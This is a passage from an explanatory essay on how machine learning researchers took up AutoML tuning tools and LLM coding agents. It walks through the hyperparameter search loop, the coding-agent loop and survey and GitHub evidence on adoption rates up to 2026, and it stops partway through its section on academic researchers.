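# How machine learning researchers took up AutoML tools and coding agents

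## What do AutoML tools and coding agents do, and what counts as using them?

AutoML (automated machine learning) is software that automatically chooses parts of a machine learning pipeline, such as the features (the input variables), the type of model, its architecture or its training settings. Coding assistants and coding agents use a language model to write and explain code, and agents also run it. Developers of both AutoML and these coding tools have promised to automate much of machine learning work. AutoML is the older idea, and Feurer and Hutter (2019), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, trace its core problem back to the 1990s. Researchers made modest use of AutoML in their everyday work, whereas language-model tools spread quickly between 2023 and 2026. The two are hard to compare because they are used at different points in a project, and because "using" a tool can mean anything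 from trying it once to handing over a day's work.

### One small project

Suppose a researcher wants to train an image classifier, a program that assigns each photograph to one of ten categories, and report its accuracy, the share of new photographs it labels correctly. She starts with the idea that blurring some of the training images at random might make the classifier more accurate. She then collects labelled photographs and splits them into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the classifier, and a test set that she doesn't use until the end.

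Next she writes code to load the images, define a neural network (layers of adjustable numbers called weights) and train it. She runs the code, and some runs crash. Once it works, she tunes the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training rather than learned during it. One is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights; a bad value can make a good method perform badly. She then analyses the results, repeating the training with and without the blur from several random starting points to see whether the gain is more than luck. Finally, she writes up the work.

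In *The Technological Emergence of AutoML*, Scriven, Kedziora and colleagues (2022) describe a longer workflow for companies, which must also deploy a model and keep it working as the incoming data change. They note that most AutoML research has concentrated on model development, in the middle of this workflow, though some has since extended to the earlier steps of cleaning data and constructing features.

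### How an AutoML tool enters

A researcher tuning a model by hand picks a learning rate, trains the model, checks its accuracy and tries another value. Hyperparameter optimization automates this search for good hyperparameters. The researcher still has to write the search space, which is the set of options the tool can choose from, and a function that returns the score to maximize.

Optuna, an open-source library for this job, shows what such a space looks like in practice. The code in Optuna's *Pythonic Search Space* offers two optimizers (rules for updating the weights), one to three layers, and between 32 and 512 channels per layer. Those choices alone allow 2,886 combinations, and she has not yet added the learning rate. The tool then works through a loop:

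1. It proposes a configuration, meaning one value for every hyperparameter.
2. Her code trains a network with those values.
3. Her code measures the accuracy on the validation set and returns it.
4. The tool records the result and proposes another configuration.

The loop stops after a number of trials that she sets (100 in the example in Optuna's *Key Features*), and she takes the best configuration. Feurer and Hutter write the goal as

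$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,V(L, A_\lambda, D_{train}, D_{valid})\,]$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the search space, $\lambda$ is one configuration, and $A_\lambda$ is the learning algorithm with those settings. $V$ is the loss $L$, a measure of error, on the validation data after $A_\lambda$ is trained on the training data. The expectation is over all the data sets she might have drawn, but she has only one, so the tool works with an estimate. Minimizing error is equivalent to maximizing accuracy, so the example in Microsoft's *Optimize hyperparameters with Optuna* can return the negative of the accuracy.

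Search methods differ in how they choose which configurations to try. Grid search takes a short list of values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination, so the number of runs grows quickly as hyperparameters are added. With four hyperparameters, 81 runs cover three values of each. If only the learning rate matters much, those 81 runs compare only three learning rates. Random search draws each configuration at random, so the same 81 runs test up to 81 different learning rates, but it does not use earlier results. Feurer and Hutter give the example of on/off settings that each have one good position and do not affect one another. With ten such settings, random search needs about 512 trials on average to find the best combination, while changing one setting at a time and keeping whatever helps needs 11.

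Bayesian optimization uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next configuration. It fits a statistical model, the surrogate, to all the scores so far. The surrogate predicts the error of any untried configuration and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function combines the two into one number, and the tool trains the configuration with the highest value. A common choice is the expected improvement, $\mathbb{E}[\max(f_{min} - y, 0)]$, where $f_{min}$ is the lowest error so far and $y$ is the new configuration's error under the surrogate. The expected improvement is high where the predicted error is low, and it can also be high where the prediction is very uncertain, which keeps the search from settling too early on the first decent region. Bayesian optimization doesn't reduce the computation in each training run, but Ray, a library that spreads computation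 over many processors, has schedulers that shorten the search by running trials in parallel and stopping the weak ones early.

Architecture search, also called neural architecture search or NAS, is automatic search for the structure of a neural network, such as its depth and the make-up of its layers. It overlaps with hyperparameter optimization. Feurer and Hutter treat the number of layers as an integer hyperparameter, with the third layer's settings active only when the network has at least three layers. So a researcher who lets Optuna choose the depth of her classifier is doing some architecture search, even if she wouldn't call it that. Scriven and colleagues place architecture search at the core of automated deep learning, the branch of AutoML for neural networks with many layers.

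In all of these methods, the tool searches only the space she defined. If a tenth of her photographs are mislabelled, the search returns the best configuration for the mislabelled data, and she cannot tell from the score that the labels are wrong.

### Completion, chat and agents

Editors could complete a half-typed name well before language models arrived, and Visual Studio Magazine (2021) likened GitHub's new tool, Copilot, to Microsoft's existing IntelliSense and IntelliCode. Copilot's suggestions were longer. The technical preview that GitHub (2021) opened on 29 June 2021 offered whole lines or entire functions, which a language model from OpenAI produced from the surrounding code. In the classifier project, the researcher types the name of a function for loading photographs and the editor proposes a body for it. She accepts it, edits it or keeps typing.

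Chat assistants followed with ChatGPT, which appeared on 30 November 2022 according to LIMSWiki's *ChatGPT*. The first sample conversation that OpenAI (2022) published with it was about code that did not work as the user expected. A researcher can now paste a crash message into a chat window, read an explanation and copy the fix back into her script. Completion and chat tools both count as coding assistants, which are language-model tools that suggest or explain code while a person edits and runs it.

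*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. In practice, a coding agent reads files, edits code, runs commands and reacts to the results with little step-by-step direction. Academic prototypes existed in 2024, and the commercial products arrived mostly in 2025. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced Claude Code, one of the best known, as a limited preview. Willison (2025), a software developer who keeps a daily blog, dates the preview to 24 February 2025. OpenAI's Codex CLI came that April.

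Say the classifier trains without crashing, but its accuracy sits at 10%, which is what guessing among ten categories would give. The researcher asks an agent to find out why and fix it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the machinery at OpenAI, and applied to her request it runs like this:

1. The harness, an ordinary program around the language model, combines her request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and details such as the current folder. The result is the prompt.
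2. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. Here it is a call to open the training script.
3. The harness carries out the call, asking her permission first if her settings require it, and appends the contents of the script to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model. This time the reply might be an edit, because the script shuffles the photographs but leaves the labels in their old order.
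5. The next call starts a short training run. The log shows accuracy climbing to 60%, and the harness appends the log too.
6. The model returns a message with no tool call in it. That ends the loop, and she reads a summary of the change.

The loop takes very little code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) includes a research prototype whose complete loop takes 18 lines, including a memory of past tool calls and a cap on the number of passes. Robbes and colleagues attribute most of an agent's performance to the language model. The harness still has to manage the length of the prompt, which grows with each pass, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Codex therefore replaces an overlong history with a shorter version.

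How much the person does while the agent works depends on the settings. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a manual mode, in which the program asks for approval before every file edit and shell command. Recent versions start in an automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky.

AutoML tools and coding agents both work in a loop, proposing something, running it and using the result to decide what to try next. An AutoML tool gets back a number and chooses its next attempt from options that a person has defined, so someone has to reduce the project to those options and a score before the tool can start. A coding agent gets back whatever text a command prints and can respond with any edit or command that its permissions allow. It can work on data, crashes or plots without that setup, and it can also write the script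 that runs an AutoML tool such as Optuna.

### Whose use?

From here on, "machine learning researcher" means someone whose main output is new methods or findings. A machine learning engineer mainly builds and runs systems. A data scientist mostly analyses an organisation's data to answer its questions, and may train models in the process. If all three worked with the same image classifier, the researcher would want to know whether the blur helps in general, the engineer would have to keep the classifier running in a phone app, and the data scientist would want to know which products appear in customers' photographs.

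Surveys seldom separate these people, and many individuals do two of the jobs in the same week. Scriven and colleagues point to the 2018 survey by Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, which drew 23,859 responses. Students made up 20% of respondents and software engineers 13%, and 60% of respondents were under 30. Respondents were also self-selected. Unless a survey like this reports researchers separately, its averages describe them only by chance.

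### What counts as use?

Uptake is the share of a stated group that uses a tool at a stated frequency. If either the group or the frequency is missing, the percentage means very little.

The loosest measure is the share of people who have *ever used* a tool, which includes those who tried it once and stopped. Counting only weekly or daily users excludes them, but it does not measure depth of use, meaning how much of a person's work goes through the tool. Someone who accepts one completed line each morning and someone who delegates most of her code are both daily users. Frequency is also hard to define when an agent runs unattended. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) reports a June 2026 surge of interest in building loops that prompt the agent automatically, so that a person does not have to prompt it at every step. A researcher who sets up such a loop on Monday and reads its results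 on Friday might say she uses the agent "twice a week" or "constantly".

The wording of the question can also mislead. Copilot and Cursor, an AI code editor, began as assistants and acquired agent functions in 2025, so a question that names the product combines two different ways of working. "Codex" was the model behind the first Copilot and is now a family of agents. Questions about AutoML have a similar problem. A researcher who writes a grid search by hand, as three nested loops in Python, has done hyperparameter optimization but may well answer that she has never used an AutoML tool.

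*Share of output*, the fraction of the code that the tool wrote, comes closer to measuring depth of use. Companies can compute it from telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker. Robbes and colleagues review a study of CodeCompose, Meta's internal assistant, in which programmers accepted 22% of the suggestions and the tool generated 8% of the company's code. Either could be reported as the headline figure, but neither shows whether anyone later rewrote the code or how long it took to check. In another study from the same review, Copilot users spent 22% of their time evaluating suggestions and 14% writing code. Code may also be the lesser part of a researcher's output.

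The last measure uses *traces in repositories*, the shared folders where programmers keep code and its history, so it needs no survey. These traces include instruction files with names that identify an agent, branches that start with the agent's name, and lines crediting the agent as co-author of a commit (a saved change). Completion tools don't leave such traces, so the method cannot compare agents with these earlier assistants. When Robbes and colleagues checked samples of about 400 flagged files, commits and pull requests (proposed changes), they found very few outright false alarms.

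Missed use is the bigger problem. Users can switch the credit line off, Codex does not sign its commits, and some people prefer to commit by hand after reading the agent's work. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had commits marked as an agent's. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) call this partial observability in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. The evidence can also overstate use, since a leftover instruction file may come from an abandoned experiment. Nor does a credit line show how closely a person supervised the work. To see whether missed or overstated use was the larger error, the group took the 500 projects with the largest falls to zero in their share of agent-marked commits. Half of them had added or changed an agent file after the fall, which suggests that they were still using agents. The group concludes that its counts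 are more likely too low than too high, and that seems right.

The undercount may be worse for researchers. Projects on topics such as language models had many agent files but average or low shares of marked commits, and the group suspects that their contributors know how to hide the marks. Projects also needed at least 10 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits to be included in the sample, so the image classifier would have been left out.

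All of these measure use, not gains. A speed gain is how much less time the same tasks take with the tool. A value gain is how much more useful work a person delivers with it, taking into account that they may choose different tasks. If an agent makes plots in a tenth of the time and the researcher then makes twenty plots for a paper that needed four, the speed gain is large but the value gain is small. Research acceleration is faster progress by a whole field or laboratory. One person's value gain may not produce it, for instance when everyone in the laboratory is waiting for the same processors.

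## How many machine learning researchers used AutoML and architecture search?

*Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* (Bouthillier and Varoquaux, 2020) found that almost half of the researchers who tuned hyperparameters for papers at these two leading conferences did so by hand, and fewer than one in ten used anything more advanced than grid search or random search. This is the most direct evidence about machine learning researchers. Most other counts of AutoML use mix researchers with engineers, data scientists and students, and range from under 2% to more than two thirds.

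### Authors at NeurIPS and ICLR

The response rate was 35.6% for NeurIPS and 48.6% for ICLR. Authors who care about careful experiments were probably more likely to answer. If so, authors at the two conferences tuned less thoroughly overall than those who replied.

Nearly all the papers with experiments involved some tuning. Turner, Eriksson and colleagues report in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* that 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 88% of the ICLR papers in the survey tuned their hyperparameters. Only 7% and 6% used a method other than manual tuning, grid search or random search. It isn't clear whether the 7% is a share of all the NeurIPS papers or only of those that tuned, but the difference is small. In the first case, about 9% of the NeurIPS authors who tuned used such a method, and in the second, about 6% of all the NeurIPS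 papers did. Almost half of the authors who tuned did so by hand, so grid search and random search together must account for a little over 40%. Bouthillier and Varoquaux report that most of the automatic tuning was grid search.

How many of these authors used AutoML therefore depends on whether grid search counts. If it does, about half of the authors who tuned used AutoML, or between 40% and 50% of all papers with experiments. But people who promise to automate machine learning usually mean tools that learn from earlier trials, such as Bayesian optimization, and the share for those was between 5% and 9%.

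The searches were also small. A typical author set three to five hyperparameters and trained fewer than 50 models to explore them. A grid with three values for each of three hyperparameters takes 27 runs, but a fourth hyperparameter raises that to 81. To stay under 50, an author with four hyperparameters can try only two values for at least two of them, which is barely any tuning for a learning rate.

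Most authors also tuned their baselines, the rival methods they compared their own against, and a typical paper had around four. They usually reported four results for each model and task to show how much the score varied, and about half of them changed the random seed (the number that fixes the random starting point) for every experiment. Bouthillier and Varoquaux worry that so few training runs bias the results. If an author tries 40 configurations of her own method and five of a rival's, hers may come out ahead even when the two are equally good. They suspect that so much of the work stayed simple because of the cost of training. *Improved Deep Learning Workflows Through Hyperparameter Optimization with Oríon*, from the Quebec institute Mila, reports that researchers there also complained of complicated tools.

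Turner and colleagues took the 7% as a sign that people who train models still needed convincing, so in 2020 they organised a competition to persuade them. The organisers ran each team's search method on tuning problems the team had never seen, and 61 of the 65 teams beat random search. That is strong evidence that better methods existed, but the competition gave each method 128 training runs per problem, in 16 rounds of eight. The typical conference author used fewer than 50, which leaves a method that learns from earlier runs with less data.

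### Evidence from papers and their code

In *Exploring Hyperparameter Usage and Tuning in Machine Learning Research*, Simon, Kolyada and colleagues (2023) studied 2,000 code repositories and their papers from Papers with Code, a site that links the two. They examined how the code set hyperparameters in three widely used libraries, scikit-learn, TensorFlow and PyTorch. Researchers left most of the available hyperparameters at their default values, and when they changed one, they set it to a constant in the code.

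This can be consistent with the 80% to 88% of conference authors who said that they tuned. A learning rate of 0.0003 in the code might be a guess, the result of a week of manual trials, or the output of a Bayesian search whose script the author never uploaded. Researchers publish the code from the end of a project, but they usually search in the middle. Simon and colleagues also found a big difference between the tuning in the code and the tuning reported in the papers, so the papers can't supply the missing information.

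Reviews of applied research also find a lot of manual tuning. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024) covers 99 papers that use deep learning to predict how fast software will run under different settings. Of these, 63 used manual tuning. Grid search was the most common automatic method, with 25 or 27 papers (the review gives both numbers), and only one paper used random search. *Systematic Literature Review on Application of Learning-based Approaches in Continuous Integration* (2024) covers 52 studies that apply machine learning to the automatic building and testing of software. Eleven used trial and error, ten kept the library's defaults, four copied settings from earlier literature, and 14 did not report how they chose settings. These papers are by software engineering researchers who use machine learning, so they are only a rough guide to the habits of people who invent new methods,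 but the pattern matches the conference survey.

Some of the 14 studies that don't mention tuning may have left it out deliberately. Textbooks forbid tuning on the test set because the settings may then suit those particular examples and the final score will look too good. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that an extreme view treats the practice as academic fraud, and it urges authors to disclose it. Researchers who expect that accusation have good reason to leave their tuning out of the paper, so counts based on the text of papers are probably too low.

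### Kaggle and the unanswered question

The largest surveys come from Kaggle, the competition platform, which questioned its members every year. Most members are not researchers, and Kaggle's own reports cover only the respondents who work as data scientists. Kaggle's *State of Data Science and Machine Learning 2019* (2019) drew on 19,717 responses, 21% of them from data scientists. It found that use of Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that builds models on Google's computers, had nearly doubled in a year. The chart's scale stops at 8%, so use had been very low before. A year earlier, AIwire (2018) reported that 3% of respondents to a survey by the publisher O'Reilly Media used cloud machine learning services of this kind.

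Other tools push the number up. One analysis of the complete 2019 answers counted everyone who named any AutoML tool, from any company or open-source project. Of the 19,717 respondents, 1,840 named at least one, 5,175 said that they used none, and 12,702 skipped the question. The share of users is then either of these:

$$\frac{1840}{19717} \approx 9\% \qquad\qquad \frac{1840}{1840 + 5175} \approx 26\%$$

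The survey supports a figure of either 9% or 26% for AutoML use, depending on what one assumes about the 64% who skipped the question. The 9% figure counts all of them as non-users, while the 26% figure assumes they would have answered in the same proportions as everyone else. If all of them had been users, the share would be 74%, so the survey alone can't narrow the answer much.

Which assumption is better depends on why people skipped the question. It was question 33, and some respondents had surely given up on the survey by then, which favours 26%. But students made up a fifth of Kaggle's sample the year before, and a student who has never heard of these tools may well leave the question blank, which favours 9%. The true figure for the whole sample is probably in between. It may be higher for researchers, because in the same analysis AutoML was more common among respondents whose jobs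 included improving state-of-the-art models. About 44% of those who used generative adversarial networks, a demanding kind of model that learns to produce realistic data, named an AutoML tool. That percentage leaves out people who skipped the question, so it is comparable to the 26%.

*Citizen Data Scientists* (2021) has the same problem two years later. It concludes that very few people in a group of Kaggle respondents with little experience knew about AutoML, because only 6% chose the tools of Google, Microsoft or Amazon and 5% said they used none. But those answers cover only about 11% of the group. If nearly everyone else skipped the question, roughly half of those who answered it were users, and we can infer little about the rest from the 6%.

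Comparing Kaggle's figures from year to year is also risky, because the group of respondents changed. The 2019 report covers roughly 4,100 data scientists. The 2020 survey had 2,675 among its 20,036 respondents, according to KDnuggets' *State of Data Science and Machine Learning 2020* (2020). Kaggle's *State of Machine Learning and Data Science 2021* (2021) covers about 3,500, and its *State of Machine Learning and Data Science Report 2022* (2022) covers nearly 2,000 out of 23,997 respondents. The 2021 report ranks Google Cloud AutoML first among AutoML tools and describes its growth as steady. That growth is believable, but it was measured among data scientists who answered a voluntary survey on a platform that Google owns.

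### Teams, repositories and shared workflows

van der Blom, Serban and colleagues (2021), in *AutoML Adoption in ML Software*, asked people to answer on behalf of their whole team. For automated model selection and hyperparameter optimization they had 307 responses: 8% of respondents said that their team had adopted it completely, 26% mostly, 35% partially and 31% not at all. So 69% of the teams had adopted it at least in part, but only 34% had gone further than that. Adoption was highest in research laboratories (94 responses), with technology companies close behind, and lower in other companies and in government.

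Teams with more than two years of experience also reported more adoption than most newer teams. This fits poorly with the idea that AutoML mainly helps beginners, and it suggests that researchers, who tend to know the subject well, were among the more likely users.

The survey's wording probably inflates these numbers. Respondents rated a statement that began "We can perform", and a team may be able to tune automatically without often doing it. A second survey dropped the word "can", and only around 20% of its 66 respondents said "not at all". The drop from 31% to 20% is weak evidence of growth, because there were so few answers and the samples differed. The second survey included 16 people who worked in Africa, for example, and the first had none.

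The second survey comes as close as any of these surveys to a figure for architecture search. One of its statements covered automated configuration of "our algorithms or the structure of our models", which was clearly the least adopted of the survey's three practices. Van der Blom and colleagues report that only around 20% to 30% of respondents had not adopted a given practice at all, so about two thirds of the teams must have claimed at least some automated configuration. It is very unlikely that so many ran architecture searches. One of the group's two interviewees, from a European technology company, thought a search over the full space too expensive to be practical. The figure is probably this high because the statement also covers configuring any algorithm, so a team with a small tuning script could answer "partially".

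At the other extreme is OpenML, a site where researchers share data sets, machine learning workflows and results. Van der Blom and colleagues cite a preliminary finding, published by Lee and co-workers in 2019, that fewer than 2% of the workflows on OpenML used AutoML. They warn that the site is a poor guide to wider use because it is mainly for research, but that makes it more relevant to a question about researchers. However, the 2% is a share of workflows, not of researchers. Someone who uploads 300 hand-built workflows and one made with an AutoML tool has used AutoML, but only one of her 301 workflows counts as AutoML use.

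In *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Automated Machine Learning Tools*, Majidi, Openja and colleagues (2022) searched GitHub in December 2021 for Python files that import any of 57 open-source AutoML tools. After they removed duplicates, copied projects and course assignments, 21,981 projects remained. Optuna had the most function calls (34,916, from 3,140 projects), while Hyperopt, an older tuning library, appeared in more projects (4,432). Three quarters of the 21,981 projects were less than five months old and had fewer than 65 commits, and three quarters had fewer than two stars.

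People used these tools mainly for tuning. Majidi and colleagues found that hyperparameter optimization made up 40.9% of the function calls, compared with 11.5% for model training. This figure is a plain average over the ten most used tools, so Ax, a library from Facebook, counts as much as Optuna, which has four times as many calls. Weighting each tool by its number of calls raises the share to about half. Architecture search barely appears in the count. AutoKeras, which searches for network structures, appeared in 550 projects, or 2.5% of the total. The real share for architecture search may be higher, because a general tuning library can also choose the number of layers.

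These figures don't give an uptake rate, because nobody counted the machine learning projects that used no AutoML tool. The 21,981 projects could be a third of all machine learning projects or a hundredth.

### Why the counts disagree

Each count would give a different label to a researcher who writes her grid search as nested loops. Bouthillier and Varoquaux would class her as an automatic tuner, while Kaggle would probably class her as a non-user, if she reached the question. If she answered for her team in the survey by van der Blom and colleagues, she might choose "partially". Majidi and colleagues would not count her, because her code imports none of the tools on their list, but if she had once tried Optuna for an afternoon and left the file on GitHub, they would still count her.

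*Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022) reports a survey of which methods respondents had ever used. Manual tuning came first and Bayesian optimization second, ahead of grid search and random search. Among conference authors, Bayesian optimization came last. The two results are compatible because only about 15% of the survey's respondents had used just one method, so most were counted under several, while the conference authors described what they did for one particular paper. The conference results are a much better guide to everyday practice.

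Some of the disagreement arises because later papers misreport earlier numbers. Calefato, Quaranta and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering*, cite van der Blom and colleagues for the claim that 20% to 30% of respondents had never used AutoML. Those respondents had said that their teams had not adopted one particular practice, and a person can use a tool that her team has not adopted. The same paragraph attributes the OpenML figure to the people who built the site and omits that it was preliminary. It also reports that the GitHub projects used AutoML mostly for model training and evaluation, although tuning was by far the largest use.

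### Using a network that someone else found by search

These figures all cover people who run a search. Many more may use what a search has produced. For example, Google researchers created EfficientNet, a family of image networks published in 2019, by running an architecture search to find a small base network and then enlarging it by a fixed rule. Anyone can now download a trained version and adapt it to new photographs in an afternoon.

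Suppose the researcher with the image classifier loads a finished network found by architecture search instead of defining her own. Her accuracy then depends on a search that someone else ran. She has not written a search space or chosen a budget, and she may not know there was a search. If van der Blom and colleagues asked whether her team used automated methods to configure the structure of its models, she could truthfully answer "not at all". Majidi and colleagues would miss her as well, since loading a finished network does not involve an AutoML tool. Architecture search could therefore matter a great deal to image research even if hardly any image researchers ran a search themselves.

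There seems to be no reliable count of how many researchers reuse searched networks in this way. Download figures are a poor substitute, because a server may download the network again every time it restarts, while a laboratory of 40 people may share one saved copy. The figures also don't separate researchers from companies or show why someone chose the network, such as for its accuracy, its small size, or its use as a baseline in an earlier paper.

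Researchers also reuse hyperparameters. The four studies of software building and testing that copied theirs from the literature relied on someone else's tuning. To a lesser degree, so did the ten that kept the defaults, since library developers often base default values on expert knowledge. One laboratory's search can set the learning rate used in hundreds of later papers without further tuning.

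### The record since 2022

There is less evidence on researchers after 2022. Nobody appears to have repeated Bouthillier and Varoquaux's survey, so the best figures on how conference authors tune hyperparameters are now more than six years old. The two reviews from 2024 cover narrow areas of software engineering, and many of the papers they include are older. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026) measures how much test-set tuning distorts results, but not how many authors do it.

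Download counts for tuning libraries such as Optuna are public and up to date, but they have the same weakness as those for EfficientNet. Many software projects reinstall every library whenever they run automatic tests, so one active project can produce thousands of downloads in a year without adding any users. A rising count could mean either that more researchers are using the tool or that the same researchers are testing their code more often.

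The biggest gap in the use of automated search is in training large language models. The typical author in 2020 trained up to 50 models to choose a handful of settings. A laboratory that spends months and a large part of its computing power on one training run can't repeat it 50 times to find a better learning rate. It can instead search on much smaller models and carry the settings over, or start from values that worked for an earlier model. Mila describes a milder form of this problem from before the boom in language models: once a single training run takes several days, a search that needs many runs becomes too expensive for most researchers, whereas someone who tunes by hand can use what they learned from similar models.

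The share of researchers who run full searches may well have fallen in language modelling, even if it rose elsewhere. This is a guess based on the costs, and no survey seems to have tested it. A new survey would also need to ask whether a coding agent did the tuning, a question that would have made no sense in 2020. An agent can now write the tuning script, run it and report the best configuration to a researcher who never opens the file.

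## How fast did coding assistants and agents spread, and how far among researchers?

The share of professional developers using Claude Code rose from about 3% in spring 2025 to about 39% in summer 2026. Nothing in the AutoML surveys grew that quickly. Researchers also took up agents, but the evidence on their use is much more limited, and the most striking figures come from a company that sells an agent.

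### Assistants before agents

JetBrains, which makes code editors and surveys developers every year, credits GitHub Copilot with bringing AI-assisted coding to wide attention in 2023 (*AI Coding Agents*, 2026). Code completion leaves no traces in repositories, so the evidence on its adoption comes mostly from surveys.

Coding assistants were common by 2025. *Agents on a leash*, from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, cites the site's 2025 Developer Survey, in which 31% of respondents used AI agents at work at least occasionally. Another 37% used only AI tools that were not autonomous, so at least 68% used AI of some kind.

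In January 2026, 28% of professional developers still used ChatGPT's chat window for programming at work, about as many as used Copilot (29%), according to JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026). Copilot's growth had stalled by then.

### A year of agents among developers

JetBrains asked about individual products in several surveys, so its figures show how quickly developers changed tools. They are shares of professional developers who used each product at work:

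| Product | April–June 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | about 3% | about 12% | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | no figure | 29% | 21% |
| Cursor | no figure | no figure | 18% | 12% |
| Codex | no figure | no figure | 3% | 16% |

The January survey had over 10,000 respondents and the summer one over 15,000. JetBrains found most of the January respondents through Instagram advertisements that did not mention AI, to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics, and then weighted the answers by region, experience and familiarity with its own products. The company also sells AI tools, which is a reason for caution, though it reported that the share of developers using its own assistant or its agent, Junie, fell from 11% to 9% over the same months.

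In the January survey, 90% of developers regularly used *some AI tool* at work, chatbots included, and 74% used a tool made specifically for programming. In the summer, JetBrains found that 90% used *coding agents* at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Agents are one kind of specialised tool, so at most about 74% of developers used them in January. If the two surveys defined use in the same way, the share using agents rose by at least 16 points in about five months.

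Stack Overflow's survey found much lower use than JetBrains' survey did weeks later. About 1,100 people answered Stack Overflow's survey in late April 2026, and 37% of them used agents daily, up from 14% a year earlier. 50% used them at least weekly, compared with 90% in JetBrains' survey. The mix of jobs explains little of this gap. Stack Overflow's respondents included students, executives and academics, but even among its full-stack developers (programmers who work on both the visible part of an application and the servers behind it), only 40% used agents daily.

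The wording of the questions probably explains more of the difference. Stack Overflow let respondents say they used AI tools that were "not autonomous", and 16% did. Some people who use Copilot mainly for completion would choose that option there but count as agent users in the JetBrains survey, which included agents "in one form or another". The shares of the seven products that JetBrains lists add up to 110%. If users had one and a half of them on average, the seven would reach only about 73% of developers, and the rest of the 90% would have to come from other products or from a broad interpretation of "agent". Stack Overflow may undercount agent users, if people who now take their questions to an agent have stopped visiting the site.

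Comparisons with Stack Overflow's 2025 survey are also uncertain. The share who used no AI rose from 14% to 21%, which is odd in a year when agents spread so fast. Some people may have given up on AI, or the smaller 2026 survey may have reached a different group of people. Even so, the increase in daily use, which accounted for 23 of the 28 points that agent use gained, is too large to attribute to a change of sample.

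### How much of the code do agents write?

In its summer survey, JetBrains also asked developers what percentage of their previous month's code at work was written entirely by agents, by the developer with some AI help, and by the developer alone. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) gives averages of about 47%, 38% and 27%.

The three shares add up to 112%. Respondents picked a range for each kind of code, such as 21% to 40%, and JetBrains used the middle of each range, so the shares didn't have to sum to 100%. Scaling them down in proportion puts the agents' share at about 42%. That figure still relies on respondents guessing from memory, and people who are pleased with a tool may well guess high.

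Developers also varied widely around the average. Agents wrote more than 80% of the code for about 22% of developers. JetBrains classed 23% of its respondents as manual coders, who still wrote around three quarters of their code without AI. People who mainly write Python, the usual language of machine learning, were in the middle of the range, at roughly 48% to 51%.

The share for Meta's completion tool, CodeCompose, was 8%. That figure comes from telemetry and JetBrains' from self-reports, so the gap between them doesn't measure growth, but respondents would have to exaggerate enormously to account for all of it.

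### What GitHub shows

Repository data provides a check on surveys because it does not depend on what people remember or report. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% had adopted one by 21 February 2026.

The low figure is a simple count. Configuration or instruction files for an agent, or an order to keep such files out of the repository, turned up in 15,467 projects. Another 12,951 had no such files but did have commits or pull requests with an agent's mark. For the high figure, the group had to estimate how many projects use agents and leave neither kind of trace. Only 61.03% of the projects with files also had marked commits, so the group assumed that marks are equally patchy in projects without files:

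$$\frac{15467 + 12951/0.6103}{128018} \approx 28.66\%$$

Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation, and it could be too low. People who keep an agent's files out of a public repository may also be more likely to turn off the line that credits the agent, in which case fewer than 61% of the projects without files would show marks of agent use.

A project with a single trace of agent use counts as an adopter, even if only one of 60 contributors uses an agent. Among projects with visible agent files, 34.6% had no commits marked as involving an agent, and in 18.8% agents contributed to more than a fifth of the commits made since adoption.

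Adoption of coding agents sped up when Claude Code appeared in late February 2025, and again in mid-May, around the time several other agents came out. It slowed in the autumn and picked up sharply at the start of 2026. In their paper on agent traces, written around October 2025, Robbes and colleagues estimated that between 15% and 20% of projects used coding agents. When they repeated the count on nearly the same projects in early April 2026, they got 26.46% to 32.89%. The low estimate had risen by more than four points in about six weeks.

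The April figures come from *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies a separate set of 12,794 projects started after 29 August 2025. Between 71.83% and 76.15% of these new projects had adopted agents. The new projects also used agents more heavily. Among projects with visible agent files, agents contributed to more than a fifth of the commits in 41.2% of the new ones, compared with 21.1% of the older ones.

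Some of this difference comes from the way the group selected projects. The new projects had only about seven months to reach the same thresholds for lines of code and commits as the older ones, and an agent makes that much easier. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 new projects use agents. If half of those 300 pass the thresholds but only a tenth of the other 700 do, the sample contains 150 projects with agents and 70 without. Measured uptake is then 68%, when the true figure is 30%. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour projects that use agents, but they can't say by how much. Many of the new projects are also tools *for* coding agents, and their developers are bound to use agents.

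Hidden use, however, leads to undercounting. The median commit without an agent's mark added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones, which is closer to the 42 lines of the median marked commit. The group finds it implausible that people suddenly began to write commits almost three times as long, and infers that agents wrote many of the unmarked ones. That seems the best explanation, though new projects also contain more first drafts, which tend to be long.

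### Academic researchers and machine learning projects

These figures all describe programmers in general. In JetBrains' surveys, developers make up roughly 90% of the sample, and the rest are AI and machine learning engineers and four other groups, such as testers and data scientists. The surveys don't list researchers as a job role.

Stack Overflow does report them separately. In its April survey, 28% of academic researchers used agents daily, against 40% of full-stack developers. The full answers put the two groups closer together than that comparison suggests:

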